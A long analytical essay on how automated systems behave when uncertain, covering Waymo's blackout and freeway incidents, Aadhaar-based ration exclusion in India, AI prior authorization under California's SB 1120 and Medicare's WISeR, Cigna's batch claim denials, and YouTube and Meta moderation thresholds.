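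Smith raised the same possibility for San Francisco, where Waymo's cars could not have received remote help if the power cut had also taken down the mobile networks. He had not asked whether the company has a backup. Waymo said that it had received more requests than its staff could handle, which suggests that the connection held on that occasion.

### Asking for less help

After the blackout, Waymo changed its cars so that they would need less confirmation. It began sending the whole fleet information about local power outages so that the cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the queue example, if each car drives for 6 minutes between requests instead of 3, the number standing still falls from 380 to 62. Doubling the staff to 140 lowers it nearly as much, to 114, but the company would have to pay the extra staff all year to prepare for a rare event.

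The safety of the change depends on how often the confirmations prevented a mistake. If the remote staff agreed with the car every time, the requests only wasted time. If they would have held a car back at one dark signal in 500, removing the check would allow about 14 bad crossings in 7,000. Waymo did not say how often staff overruled the car, although it presumably has the records, or how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a request.

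Information about the outage might improve the cars' decisions as well as speed them up. When a car detects a single dark signal, it might be unable to rule out that its camera has missed a light. If it also has data showing that the power is out across the district, it has good reason to treat the signal as a four-way stop. Cars with this data would request help less often because they were less uncertain, which is better than lowering the confidence they need.

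### Cars that went on when they should have stopped

Waymo's cars have also made the opposite error. The company opened its California freeway service in November 2025. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 13 incidents in freeway work zones around Phoenix and San Francisco the following April and May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled the cars in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

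The problem came back on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

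On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the DMV had imposed an earlier restriction, and that the new incidents came after Waymo had made corrections. Waymo must now show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will consider lifting the ban.

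Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume the service. It also suspended freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

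No source links Waymo's decision to make its cars bolder after the blackout to their later driving into work zones. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* comes closest. It mentions earlier reports that Waymo had made its cars drive more aggressively, but it does not refer to dark signals. The update after the blackout concerned intersections without power, and freeways have no traffic lights of that kind.

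Another, simpler explanation is failed detection. The June recall dealt with software that failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. If a car doesn't recognise a closure, its uncertainty about continuing stays low, so it neither stops nor requests help, however cautious its threshold is. Medical models show the same weakness when they make confident errors. To fix it, a company has to improve the car's detection or keep the car away from places where detection is poor.

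On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one of which concerns closed freeway lanes. Each recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company was still working on the remedy, The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until the remedy is ready. The main advantage of this default is that it doesn't depend on a car detecting its own uncertainty. Its drawback is that passengers make longer journeys on city streets or take another taxi.

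The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and it arose from a clear example of a bad default. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which relays the company's filing, describes a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

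In the terms used for locks and computers, the car failed open, because it treated the loss of the officer's signal as permission to go. A fail-closed rule would have kept it waiting until it detected the officer waving it on. But an officer may walk away without giving another signal, and the car would then block the intersection until somebody intervened. Requesting remote assistance after a short wait would be a reasonable compromise when few cars need it. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this problem in early November.

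### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo answers its critics mainly with its crash record. The company claims that, over the miles its cars have driven without a person at the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. These figures depend on which human drivers and roads Waymo chooses for the comparison. But if they are even roughly right, the cars prevent many injuries, and a city that banned them because of one night's failures could end up with more people hurt.

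Independent reporting supports part of the claim. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled last year because the company put more cars on the road. The rate helps compare Waymo with human drivers, while the total matters more to a fire department that has to attend the crashes.

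Crash statistics, however, omit most of the harm that a stopped car does. A car that blocks a fire engine or delays an ambulance for 40 minutes has not crashed, so if the patient in the ambulance dies, the death will not appear in Waymo's crash record. The statistics also omit near misses in which a car keeps going when it should stop. According to AutoSpies, Waymo reported 11 entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, none of which caused a collision. Entering a work zone is dangerous even when nobody is hit, because people may be standing there.

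Measuring both kinds of harm would require different numbers. For cars that stop, a city would want to know how many minutes they blocked a traffic lane per million miles, and how often they delayed an emergency vehicle. For cars that keep going, it would want to know how many closed lanes they entered per thousand encountered, because 11 entries could be many or few depending on how often the cars met a closure. Probably only Waymo has the data for most of these figures. When the supervisors asked in March how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic during the blackout, the company declined to say.

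## Welfare and insurance decisions that refuse by default

When a welfare or insurance system cannot confirm a claim, its default of withholding food, money or treatment usually harms the claimant, whereas a stopped robotaxi mostly harms other people on the road. India has applied such a default in its Public Distribution System (PDS), which provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local ration shops. In 2016 and 2017, the eastern state of Jharkhand began to require a fingerprint from people collecting their grain.

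A member of the household put a finger on a scanner in the shop. A central service compared the print with the one stored under that person's Aadhaar number, the 12-digit identity number that India issues to residents. The dealer handed over the grain if the two matched, and otherwise the default was no ration. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on wrongly refused people to complain, but that is hard for a hungry family that depends on the only shop in the village.

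### How a fingerprint becomes a refusal

A fingerprint matcher typically finds the points where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two, and records the position and direction of each. It then shifts and rotates the points from one print over those from another and scores how well they line up. Two presses of the same finger never produce exactly the same points, because skin stretches and dirt or wear hides some of the ridges. The operator therefore has to choose a minimum score for accepting a match. Raising this threshold lets fewer impostors through but rejects more genuine people.

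Lowering the threshold only modestly reduces the number of genuine people rejected. *Comparison to PFT II*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives error rates for several sets of fingerprints. On the most difficult set, the matcher rejected 2.34% of genuine pairs when it accepted one false pair in 10,000, and 1.78% when it accepted one in 100. Accepting a hundred times as many impostors would spare only about a quarter of the genuine people it rejected. At the stricter setting, the rejection rate was ten times as high on the most difficult set as on the easiest, so the condition of the prints mattered far more than the threshold.

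Early field tests of Aadhaar, in a presentation hosted by NIST, point the same way. All the figures in this table are for a setting that accepts one impostor in 10,000:

| Fingers and attempts | Genuine people rejected |
|---|---|
| A fixed finger (right thumb or right index), one scanner | 13.3% and 17.3% |
| Each person's best finger, one attempt, same scanner | 2.0% |
| Best finger, one attempt, average of 14 good scanners | 4.9% |
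| Best finger, three attempts, same 14 scanners | 2.5% |
| Two best fingers, three attempts, same 14 scanners | 0.7% |

The tests also found that 1.9% of people could not use fingerprints reliably, and the presentation's summary of achievable accuracy covers only the other 98%. Eye-screening studies similarly leave out ungradable photographs.

Failure rates in actual use vary widely. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) reports that 2.5% of authentications failed there in December 2017, affecting 94,030 ration cards. Only 5,264 cards failed in both November and December, so most of the failures did not persist. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* gives a 2018 failure rate of 12% for government services across India, a figure the head of the Aadhaar authority presented to the Supreme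 Court. The two rates probably count different things, and neither measures how many people went home without food.

A failed match is also weak evidence of fraud when fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 people come to collect rations and 30 of them are impostors. With one attempt on the best finger, the scanner would reject about 48 genuine people along with the 30 impostors, so more than 60% of its refusals would be wrong. With fewer impostors that share would be even higher, and 30 is a high estimate, because a survey in Jharkhand found that at most 3% of ration cards were fake.

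### What the Jharkhand trial found

That survey was part of a randomised trial by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), reported in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (earlier circulated as *Balancing Corruption and Exclusion*). The trial covered 132 blocks, or sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries. The researchers randomly chose 87 blocks to start fingerprint checks early, and the other 45 served as the control group until May 2017. They measured leakage, the gap between the grain the government sent to dealers and the grain households said they received.

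The checks did not reduce leakage. Leakage in the control blocks had already fallen to about 20%, from more than 80% in the state a decade earlier, and little of what remained involved false identities. Dealers commonly gave a household less than its full ration and kept the rest, which a fingerprint check cannot prevent because it confirms only the recipient's identity, not the amount of rice handed over.

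On average, households received about as much grain as before, but collecting it cost them roughly 17% more, including the value of their time. But households with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card lost about a tenth of the value of their rations.

Both sides of the later dispute accept most of this. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze et al. had surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand and concluded that the checks caused "pain without gain". They think the trial confirms this, and Muralidharan and his co-authors agree that the results for the checks alone fit that description. The two sides disagree about what the state did next.

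### Charging dealers for grain they no longer had

The government could use the fingerprint records to calculate how much grain each dealer should have left. By the end of June 2017, the average dealer in the treatment blocks had, on paper, more than 7.7 tonnes of undistributed grain, about a month's supply. In July the state began deducting these stocks from new deliveries, a policy it called reconciliation.

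The logic is sound if the grain is still in the shop, but many dealers had already disposed of some or all of it. Some told villagers that no grain had arrived that month.

Deliveries in the treatment blocks fell by about 38% on average. Drèze et al. calculate from the trial's data that households bore 49% of the reduction over the following four months, through smaller rations or none. In July alone, an additional 1.6 million people in those blocks, or 13% of beneficiaries, received nothing. Dealers and households complained, officials granted exemptions, and the state dropped the policy within four months. The policy resumed in August 2018, after the study ended.

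Muralidharan and colleagues say that corruption fell under the reforms, while 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze et al. object that the fall was temporary, that it was measured by a before-and-after comparison rather than the randomised trial, and that the state had only recovered some of what was stolen earlier. Their case is stronger, because the effect had largely faded within three months. Reconciliation might still work. Disruption was milder in the control blocks, where dealers had accumulated only two months of surplus, and Muralidharan and colleagues infer that a fresh start with no old debts might have reduced leakage without harm. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

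### Missing links and failed matches

In Jharkhand, many people lost their rations before using a fingerprint scanner, so the scanner is not to blame for every case of what is often called "biometric exclusion."

On 27 March 2017 the state's chief secretary announced that ration cards without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. The government later listed the mass cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements. Its figures for cancelled cards ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The trial's survey data indicate that most of the cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than others. According to Drèze et al., nobody told these households that their cards had been cancelled or why.

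Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl from one of the families, died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger. Deccan Herald (2017) reported that activists alleged she had starved because the family's card was not linked.

These losses came from a default that deleted any record without a link by a certain date. No threshold was involved, and a perfect scanner would not have prevented them. A household could have avoided deletion with a warning and some help with the paperwork, or the state could have visited before cancelling the card.

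A failed match requires a different remedy, such as another finger, a better scanner or another way to prove identity. Losses in the trial were concentrated among unlinked households, which suggests that failed matches alone deprived fewer households of grain than missing links did. But the dealers' behaviour may have hidden some of the harm. Drèze and his co-authors describe a widow whose worn fingerprints never match and who lives alone, so she can't send another member of her household to the shop. Before reconciliation, the dealer gave her rice anyway, because he lost nothing by doing so. After reconciliation, any grain he gave her without a recorded match would be deducted from his next delivery.

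### An override that makes work for the person who grants it

The government defends the rule by arguing that Aadhaar prevents people from collecting benefits under invented names and lets entitled people prove who they are. It has also said repeatedly that a failed match must not lead to a refusal. The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, set out this position in *As per Aadhaar Act, No Denial for Want of Aadhaar* (2018). If verification fails for technical reasons, the agency providing the benefit must identify the person by other means, pay out as normal and record the case in an exception register, and it breaks the law if it refuses instead.

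The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Aadhaar Related Technical Glitches* (2020), an answer to a question in parliament, lists the alternatives offices may use: adding iris scanners, sending a one-time password by phone, or accepting the Aadhaar card itself and recording the transaction.

On paper, the system is not fail-closed, but in practice the dealer has to do extra work to say yes. Under the central government's order of October 2017, dealers had to record exceptions separately, and states had to audit them every month, with visits to check for misuse. A dealer who feeds the widow may therefore have to explain himself to an inspector, but he has no form to fill in if he sends her away. The audits are reasonable, since a dealer could invent exceptions and sell the grain, but an inspector who looks only at exceptions will never find the people the dealer refused.

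Technical alternatives can also fail. The Indian School of Business' *Aadhaar-enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* found that one-time passwords failed 18% of the time, compared with 0.5% for fingerprints. This may be partly because people turn to the password when they already have a problem, but anyone who relies on it as a backup still faces the higher rate.

Official evidence on wrongful refusals is thin. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Error Rate of Aadhaar Biometric Authentication* (2018) still cited a 2012 test that put fingerprint accuracy at 98%. Seven years later, a member of parliament asked whether any survey had measured how many genuine beneficiaries lost benefits because verification failed. The ministry's reply, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), cites more than 130 billion authentications and describes the alternatives,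 but cites no such survey.

### Face recognition for nutrition rations

The same reply recommends face authentication for elderly people and manual workers, whose fingerprints are often worn. By then, the government had made a face scan compulsory for another food programme.

India gives take-home rations to pregnant women, new mothers and young children through anganwadi centres, which provide childcare and nutrition in villages and poor city districts. The News Minute's *Facial recognition on Poshan app* reports that the Ministry of Women and Child Development ordered the use of face recognition for these rations on 30 May 2025. The rule took effect on 1 July. A worker points a phone at the woman's face, and the Poshan Tracker app compares her with a stored photograph. BOOM's *When a Face Scan Decides Who Eats and Who Keeps Their Job* describes a worker asking a woman to pull her scarf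 over her head because she had worn it that way in the stored photograph.

The government argues that the app replaced 11 paper registers and that identity checks stop rations from going to people who do not exist. The Press Information Bureau, its publicity office, also presents face recognition as proof that a ration reached the person entitled to it.

By August 2025, 76.9% of beneficiaries had completed the electronic identity check that the system requires, according to I-CONnect's *Automating Exclusion*. By June 2026 the share was nearly 98%, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The increase makes the rule look much less harmful than it did at the start, but the remaining 2% could still be nearly a million children, based on the total of 47.3 million in ministry figures for December 2025 (Deccan Herald, *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take-home ration scheme*).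 This is only a rough indication of scale, because the December figures are not fully consistent with one another.

The 98% also doesn't measure access to food, because the app may still fail to recognise a woman on the day she comes for her ration, even if she has completed the check once. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, March 2026) describes a woman who needed ten minutes of attempts, in better light and without her headscarf, before the phone recognised her face, and others who left without food.

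People missing from the register do not count towards the completion rate. Decode's *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) describes a four-year-old in Jharkhand who attends a government preschool every day but is not in the app because of a problem with her birth certificate. Her case is another missing link, not a failed match. If officials remove such children from the register or never add them, the completion rate rises.

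Journalists have documented wrongful refusals, but their cases don't show how often these happen. The ministry could measure this by having the app log every failed scan and whether the person later received the ration. When South First reported on the scheme in August 2026, the ministry had given no figures for rations delayed or denied because of failed checks.

### Software that may approve but not refuse

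California has adopted nearly the opposite rule for health insurance. Insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing a treatment, a process called prior authorization, and many use software to sort the requests. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an artificial intelligence, algorithm or other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

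The law also bars the software from relying solely on data about groups of patients, and requires that regulators be able to inspect it. Insurers generally read the law as allowing them to approve requests automatically. The law does not cover everyone in California, because state insurance law does not govern Medicare or most plans that large employers fund themselves.

Under an approve-only rule, the insurer rather than the patient bears the model's unchecked errors. If the model wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer pays for it and has the records and the motive to find the mistake. A patient who is wrongly refused may accept the refusal as a medical judgement. The rule therefore limits unchecked errors to wrongful approvals, which the insurer is likely to notice.

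Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a similar experiment in January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers 13 services in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI to assess requests, and a qualified clinician must review every denial. The table compares the three arrangements:

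| | Can software refuse alone? | Extra work falls on | While nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jharkhand ration shops | In practice, yes | The dealer who says yes | The household has no grain |
| California's SB 1120 | No | The insurer that says no | The patient waits, though software may not cause the delay |
| WISeR | No | The company that says no | The patient waits, or the provider treats without assurance of payment |

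### The first months of WISeR

The best evidence so far comes from about 1,000 pages of records from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of the programme, obtained the records through a lawsuit and chose which parts to highlight.

Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its performance. A high denial rate might be partly justified, because CMS chose services it considered prone to waste and fraud. Independent doctors would have to review a random sample of the denied requests to determine how many denials were wrong.

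The evidence on delay is clearer, because delay can be measured without judging whether the treatment was necessary. CMS says that companies should respond within 72 hours, but its status reports show that many did not, and one request waited 83 days. According to Senator Cantwell's office, answers took an average of 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's hospitals in April 2026, and almost 100 patients were waiting for epidural injections for pain. Providers elsewhere described patients in tears over postponed procedures. These accounts come from a politician's office and from a feedback form, which people with complaints are more likely to fill in, but they are consistent with CMS's records.

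Human review of denials does not prevent the harm caused by unanswered requests. An unanswered request is not a denial, so no clinician has to sign it, yet the patient still goes without treatment. A rule that approved any request left unanswered after 72 hours would shift the burden of delay from patients to Medicare, which would then have a reason to press the companies for faster answers.

One company, Innovaccer, which handles requests from Ohio, defaulted to approval. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Because CMS would not postpone the start, the company said it would approve everything until the software was ready. Failing open in this way was probably the least harmful choice for patients in a payment system with untested software, though it defeated the programme's purpose while it lasted. Even so, by March providers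 in Ohio were complaining of waits of several weeks.

The official instructions also show this haste. According to the version history in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the agency revised the guide nine days before the launch to reflect changes in how it pays the companies. It did not clarify the time limit for decisions until 27 February, eight weeks after the launch.

Appeals are the usual protection against a wrongful denial, but here a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A clinic must therefore risk not being paid, and if it won't, the patient has no denied claim to appeal. EFF's account of the records doesn't give the number of appeals, but a low number would be poor evidence that the denials were right.

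The payment rules make the shortage of appeals more serious. The companies earn money for each request they deny, unless the denial is reversed on appeal. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial, and one in ten wrongful denials is successfully appealed. The company then earns an average of $90 per wrongful denial. CMS says it guards against this by tying payment to the timeliness and accuracy of decisions, but according to the records, poor scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Even with the full reduction, the company would earn an average of $81 per wrongful denial.

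*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, projected a modest effect in the first year because relatively few patients use the affected services. Most of the spending on these services goes to skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds and whose prices have risen steeply. There is a good case for checking such claims before paying them. But CMS planners listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, where delay would do far more harm.

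Congress may end the experiment first. A bill introduced in December 2025 would prohibit WISeR and similar models. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes how a finding by the Government Accountability Office opened a second route to repeal.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Both SB 1120 and WISeR depend on the person who signs the denial, but a dispute over the insurer Cigna shows that this person can sign with very little review. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject a batch of claims without opening the patients' files.

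According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for those two months, and the savings from such a system come largely from skipping that review.

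Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx used no artificial intelligence, only simple code matching, and was meant to pay doctors faster for routine tests. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they never denied anybody care, and that providers could appeal or resubmit a claim with the right code.

Some of this is persuasive. A wrong code is a clerical error, and a doctor does not need to study a patient's history to spot one. Whether the sorting software counts as AI also makes little difference to the patient. But a refusal after treatment can still leave the patient with the bill, even if nobody withheld care. And if the only question was whether two codes matched, the doctor's signature seems to have served only to satisfy laws and insurance contracts that require a medical judgement.

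Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, and in March 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed. A central question is whether PxDx complied with insurance plans that promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

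SB 1120 would deal with some of Cigna's defences, because it covers any algorithm or software tool and applies to reviews before and after treatment. It also requires the reviewer to consider the patient's individual circumstances, which seems incompatible with rejecting claims in batches. A regulator would still have to discover that a reviewer had not opened the file, because the signature on a denial does not show this.

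### When human review is a real safeguard

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice and sometimes override its good advice, and telling them to exercise judgement doesn't reliably change that. He also argues that requiring oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its errors, then blame that person for the errors they miss.

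In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians treated patients less accurately after seeing wrong predictions, which supports the first objection. That objection has limits, since the German radiologists often overruled the software's warnings and Allegheny County's hotline workers caught many wrong scores. But an insurance reviewer, unlike those workers, sees only the file and may have a quota to meet.

In an invented example, an insurer receives 1,000 requests, 900 of them for treatment the patient needs. Software approves 800 of the needed treatments and passes the other 200 requests to a doctor, who should approve half of them. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each request needs 33 hours and might wrongly refuse 5 patients. A doctor who refuses all 200 at Cigna's reported pace takes four minutes and wrongly refuses 100. In both cases, the insurer could claim to have followed an approve-only rule,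 because the software denied nobody and a doctor signed every refusal.

Green would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to show that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review. Few insurers or agencies could do this today. Critics might say the requirement would delay useful systems, and insurers can reasonably argue that automation helps patients when it approves care quickly. Georgetown CHIR notes that some private Medicare plans credit AI tools with helping clinical decisions and reducing paperwork. An approve-only system could still approve care quickly while the agency tests the oversight of refusals.

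An auditor could run a simple test by placing requests that independent doctors have judged justified in the reviewers' ordinary queue, unmarked, and counting how many the reviewers refuse. If they refuse nearly all of them, requiring their signatures does not protect patients. CMS could run this test on the WISeR companies and cut their payments by more than 10% when they fail.

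## Content moderation when the classifier is uncertain

A post on a social media platform is always either visible or hidden, so the platform must choose one even while its classifier is uncertain whether the post breaks the rules. Hiding a harmless post loses it viewers who may never return, but leaving a harmful one visible lets more people see it.

YouTube and Meta have changed this default in opposite directions, and both have published figures. In spring 2020, YouTube let its classifiers remove more videos without human review. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began to require more confidence before its classifiers removed posts.

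### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's classifiers normally flag suspicious videos for people to assess. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic kept most reviewers at home, the company considered removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. The alternative was to let the classifiers remove videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless.

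YouTube chose the second option because it put protecting viewers first. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger children. To limit the harm to creators, YouTube added staff to handle appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes, its penalties against a channel, for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

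The counts in this table come from YouTube's transparency reports, as relayed by Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*, MyJoyOnline and The Verge Today:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
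| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | just over 41,000 | more than 160,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |

By these counts, removals rose 87% from the previous quarter, although YouTube said they had more than doubled. Removals were 27% higher than in the same months of 2019, when YouTube removed 9.0 million videos.

YouTube began bringing back more reviewers the following quarter. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter. The company also needs reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers, so it could not have done without reviewers indefinitely.

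YouTube's post does not include an estimate of how many people watched harmful videos before and after the change, so its figures provide some evidence about the harm of over-removal but very little about the benefit.

### What appeals leave out

The videos YouTube reinstated equal 1.4% of its removals in the second quarter, but that is not the error rate, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube wrongly removed about 5.6 million videos that quarter. That estimate is probably much too high, because creators with a good case are more likely to appeal. Still, the published counts are compatible with a few hundred thousand to a few million wrongful removals.

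The pause in strikes may have widened the gap. A creator whose channel is at risk has a strong reason to appeal, while one who loses an old video without any penalty might not. If so, YouTube received fewer complaints about the removals that nobody had checked.

The success rate of appeals is more informative than their number. Creators appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters but won twice as often in the second. The most likely explanation is that a larger share of removals was wrong. A change in who appealed may also have contributed, and The Verge Today notes that some reinstatements may result from appeals filed in an earlier quarter.

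### Meta raises its threshold

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the opposite change on 7 January 2025. Meta would aim its automated filters at illegal content and severe violations, and would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing anything, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

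For lesser violations, a post stays up by default until a user reports it. This spares people whose harmless posts the filters would have removed, but it also means someone usually has to see bullying before Meta acts on it, and that person is often the target. Meta still hides such content from teenagers without waiting for a report.

Meta had reason to think its filters were removing too much. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That estimate excludes action against large spam attacks. EFF welcomed the admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes but strongly condemned the changes Meta made to its hate-speech rules at the same time.

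To reduce the errors, Meta switched off the automated systems that made too many while it worked on improving them. It raised the thresholds of others and required several layers of review for some removals. By the end of March 2025, it reported half as many mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. By the summer, the reduction was more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

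### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

A company that removes half as many posts will make half as many wrongful removals even if its accuracy stays the same. SMEX, a digital-rights group, argues that Meta's figures look better partly because it is searching for fewer violations. The counts support this. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and on 5.1 million pieces of bullying or harassment, down from 7.9 million.

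Accuracy has improved less than the number of mistakes suggests. Meta now publishes its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in eleven or twelve is therefore still wrong, compared with the earlier estimate of one or two in ten.

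If 15% of removals were wrong before the change and 9% afterwards, removals would have to fall by 58% for mistakes to fall by 75%. This check is rough because the 75% figure is for the United States and the precision figures are global, but it suggests that removing less content accounts for much of the fall in mistakes.

The gain is still real, because people whose harmless posts stay up benefit whether the filter became more accurate or Meta stopped using it. But precision does not measure how many harmful posts Meta leaves up. A filter that removed only ten posts a day, all of them harmful, would have a precision of 100% however many others it missed.

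### Measuring what stayed up

Meta estimates how much harmful content remains through prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. To calculate it, the company labels a sample of what people viewed. In the first quarter after the change, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose more and has continued to fluctuate:

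| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

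The prevalence of violent images rose again in the second quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to its changes to reduce mistakes. This rise is the clearest evidence that some of the harm moved from people whose posts Meta wrongly removed to people who saw violent images. The size of the shift is unknown. Prevalence in 2026 is about three times the late 2024 figure, but the two figures are not comparable because reviewers now label the samples differently.

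Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that the next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, which could allow larger samples. But if the model that labels the samples misses the same violating posts as the model that removes posts, those posts will stay up and also go uncounted. Outside researchers would need to label some of the samples themselves to detect this.

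Changes to the rules can also alter prevalence without changing what people see. If 10 views in every 10,000 are of hateful posts and the company then permits the posts behind 4 of those views, prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.06%. Meta loosened its rules on hate speech the same month it raised its thresholds, and applied the new rules worldwide at once, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025). Stable prevalence of hateful content since then is therefore weak evidence that users see no more of it.

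Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside report with much worse results, based on comments aimed at US lawmakers. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 before the change to more than 30,000 after it, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. Direct threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900. Some of the increase could reflect angrier politics or more comments overall, and politicians attract far more abuse than most users. Even so, the count shows that abuse of a particular group can multiply while the average across Facebook stays almost flat.

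The Center for Countering Digital Hate had warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. According to Meta's counts, enforcement in both areas fell steeply but did not stop.

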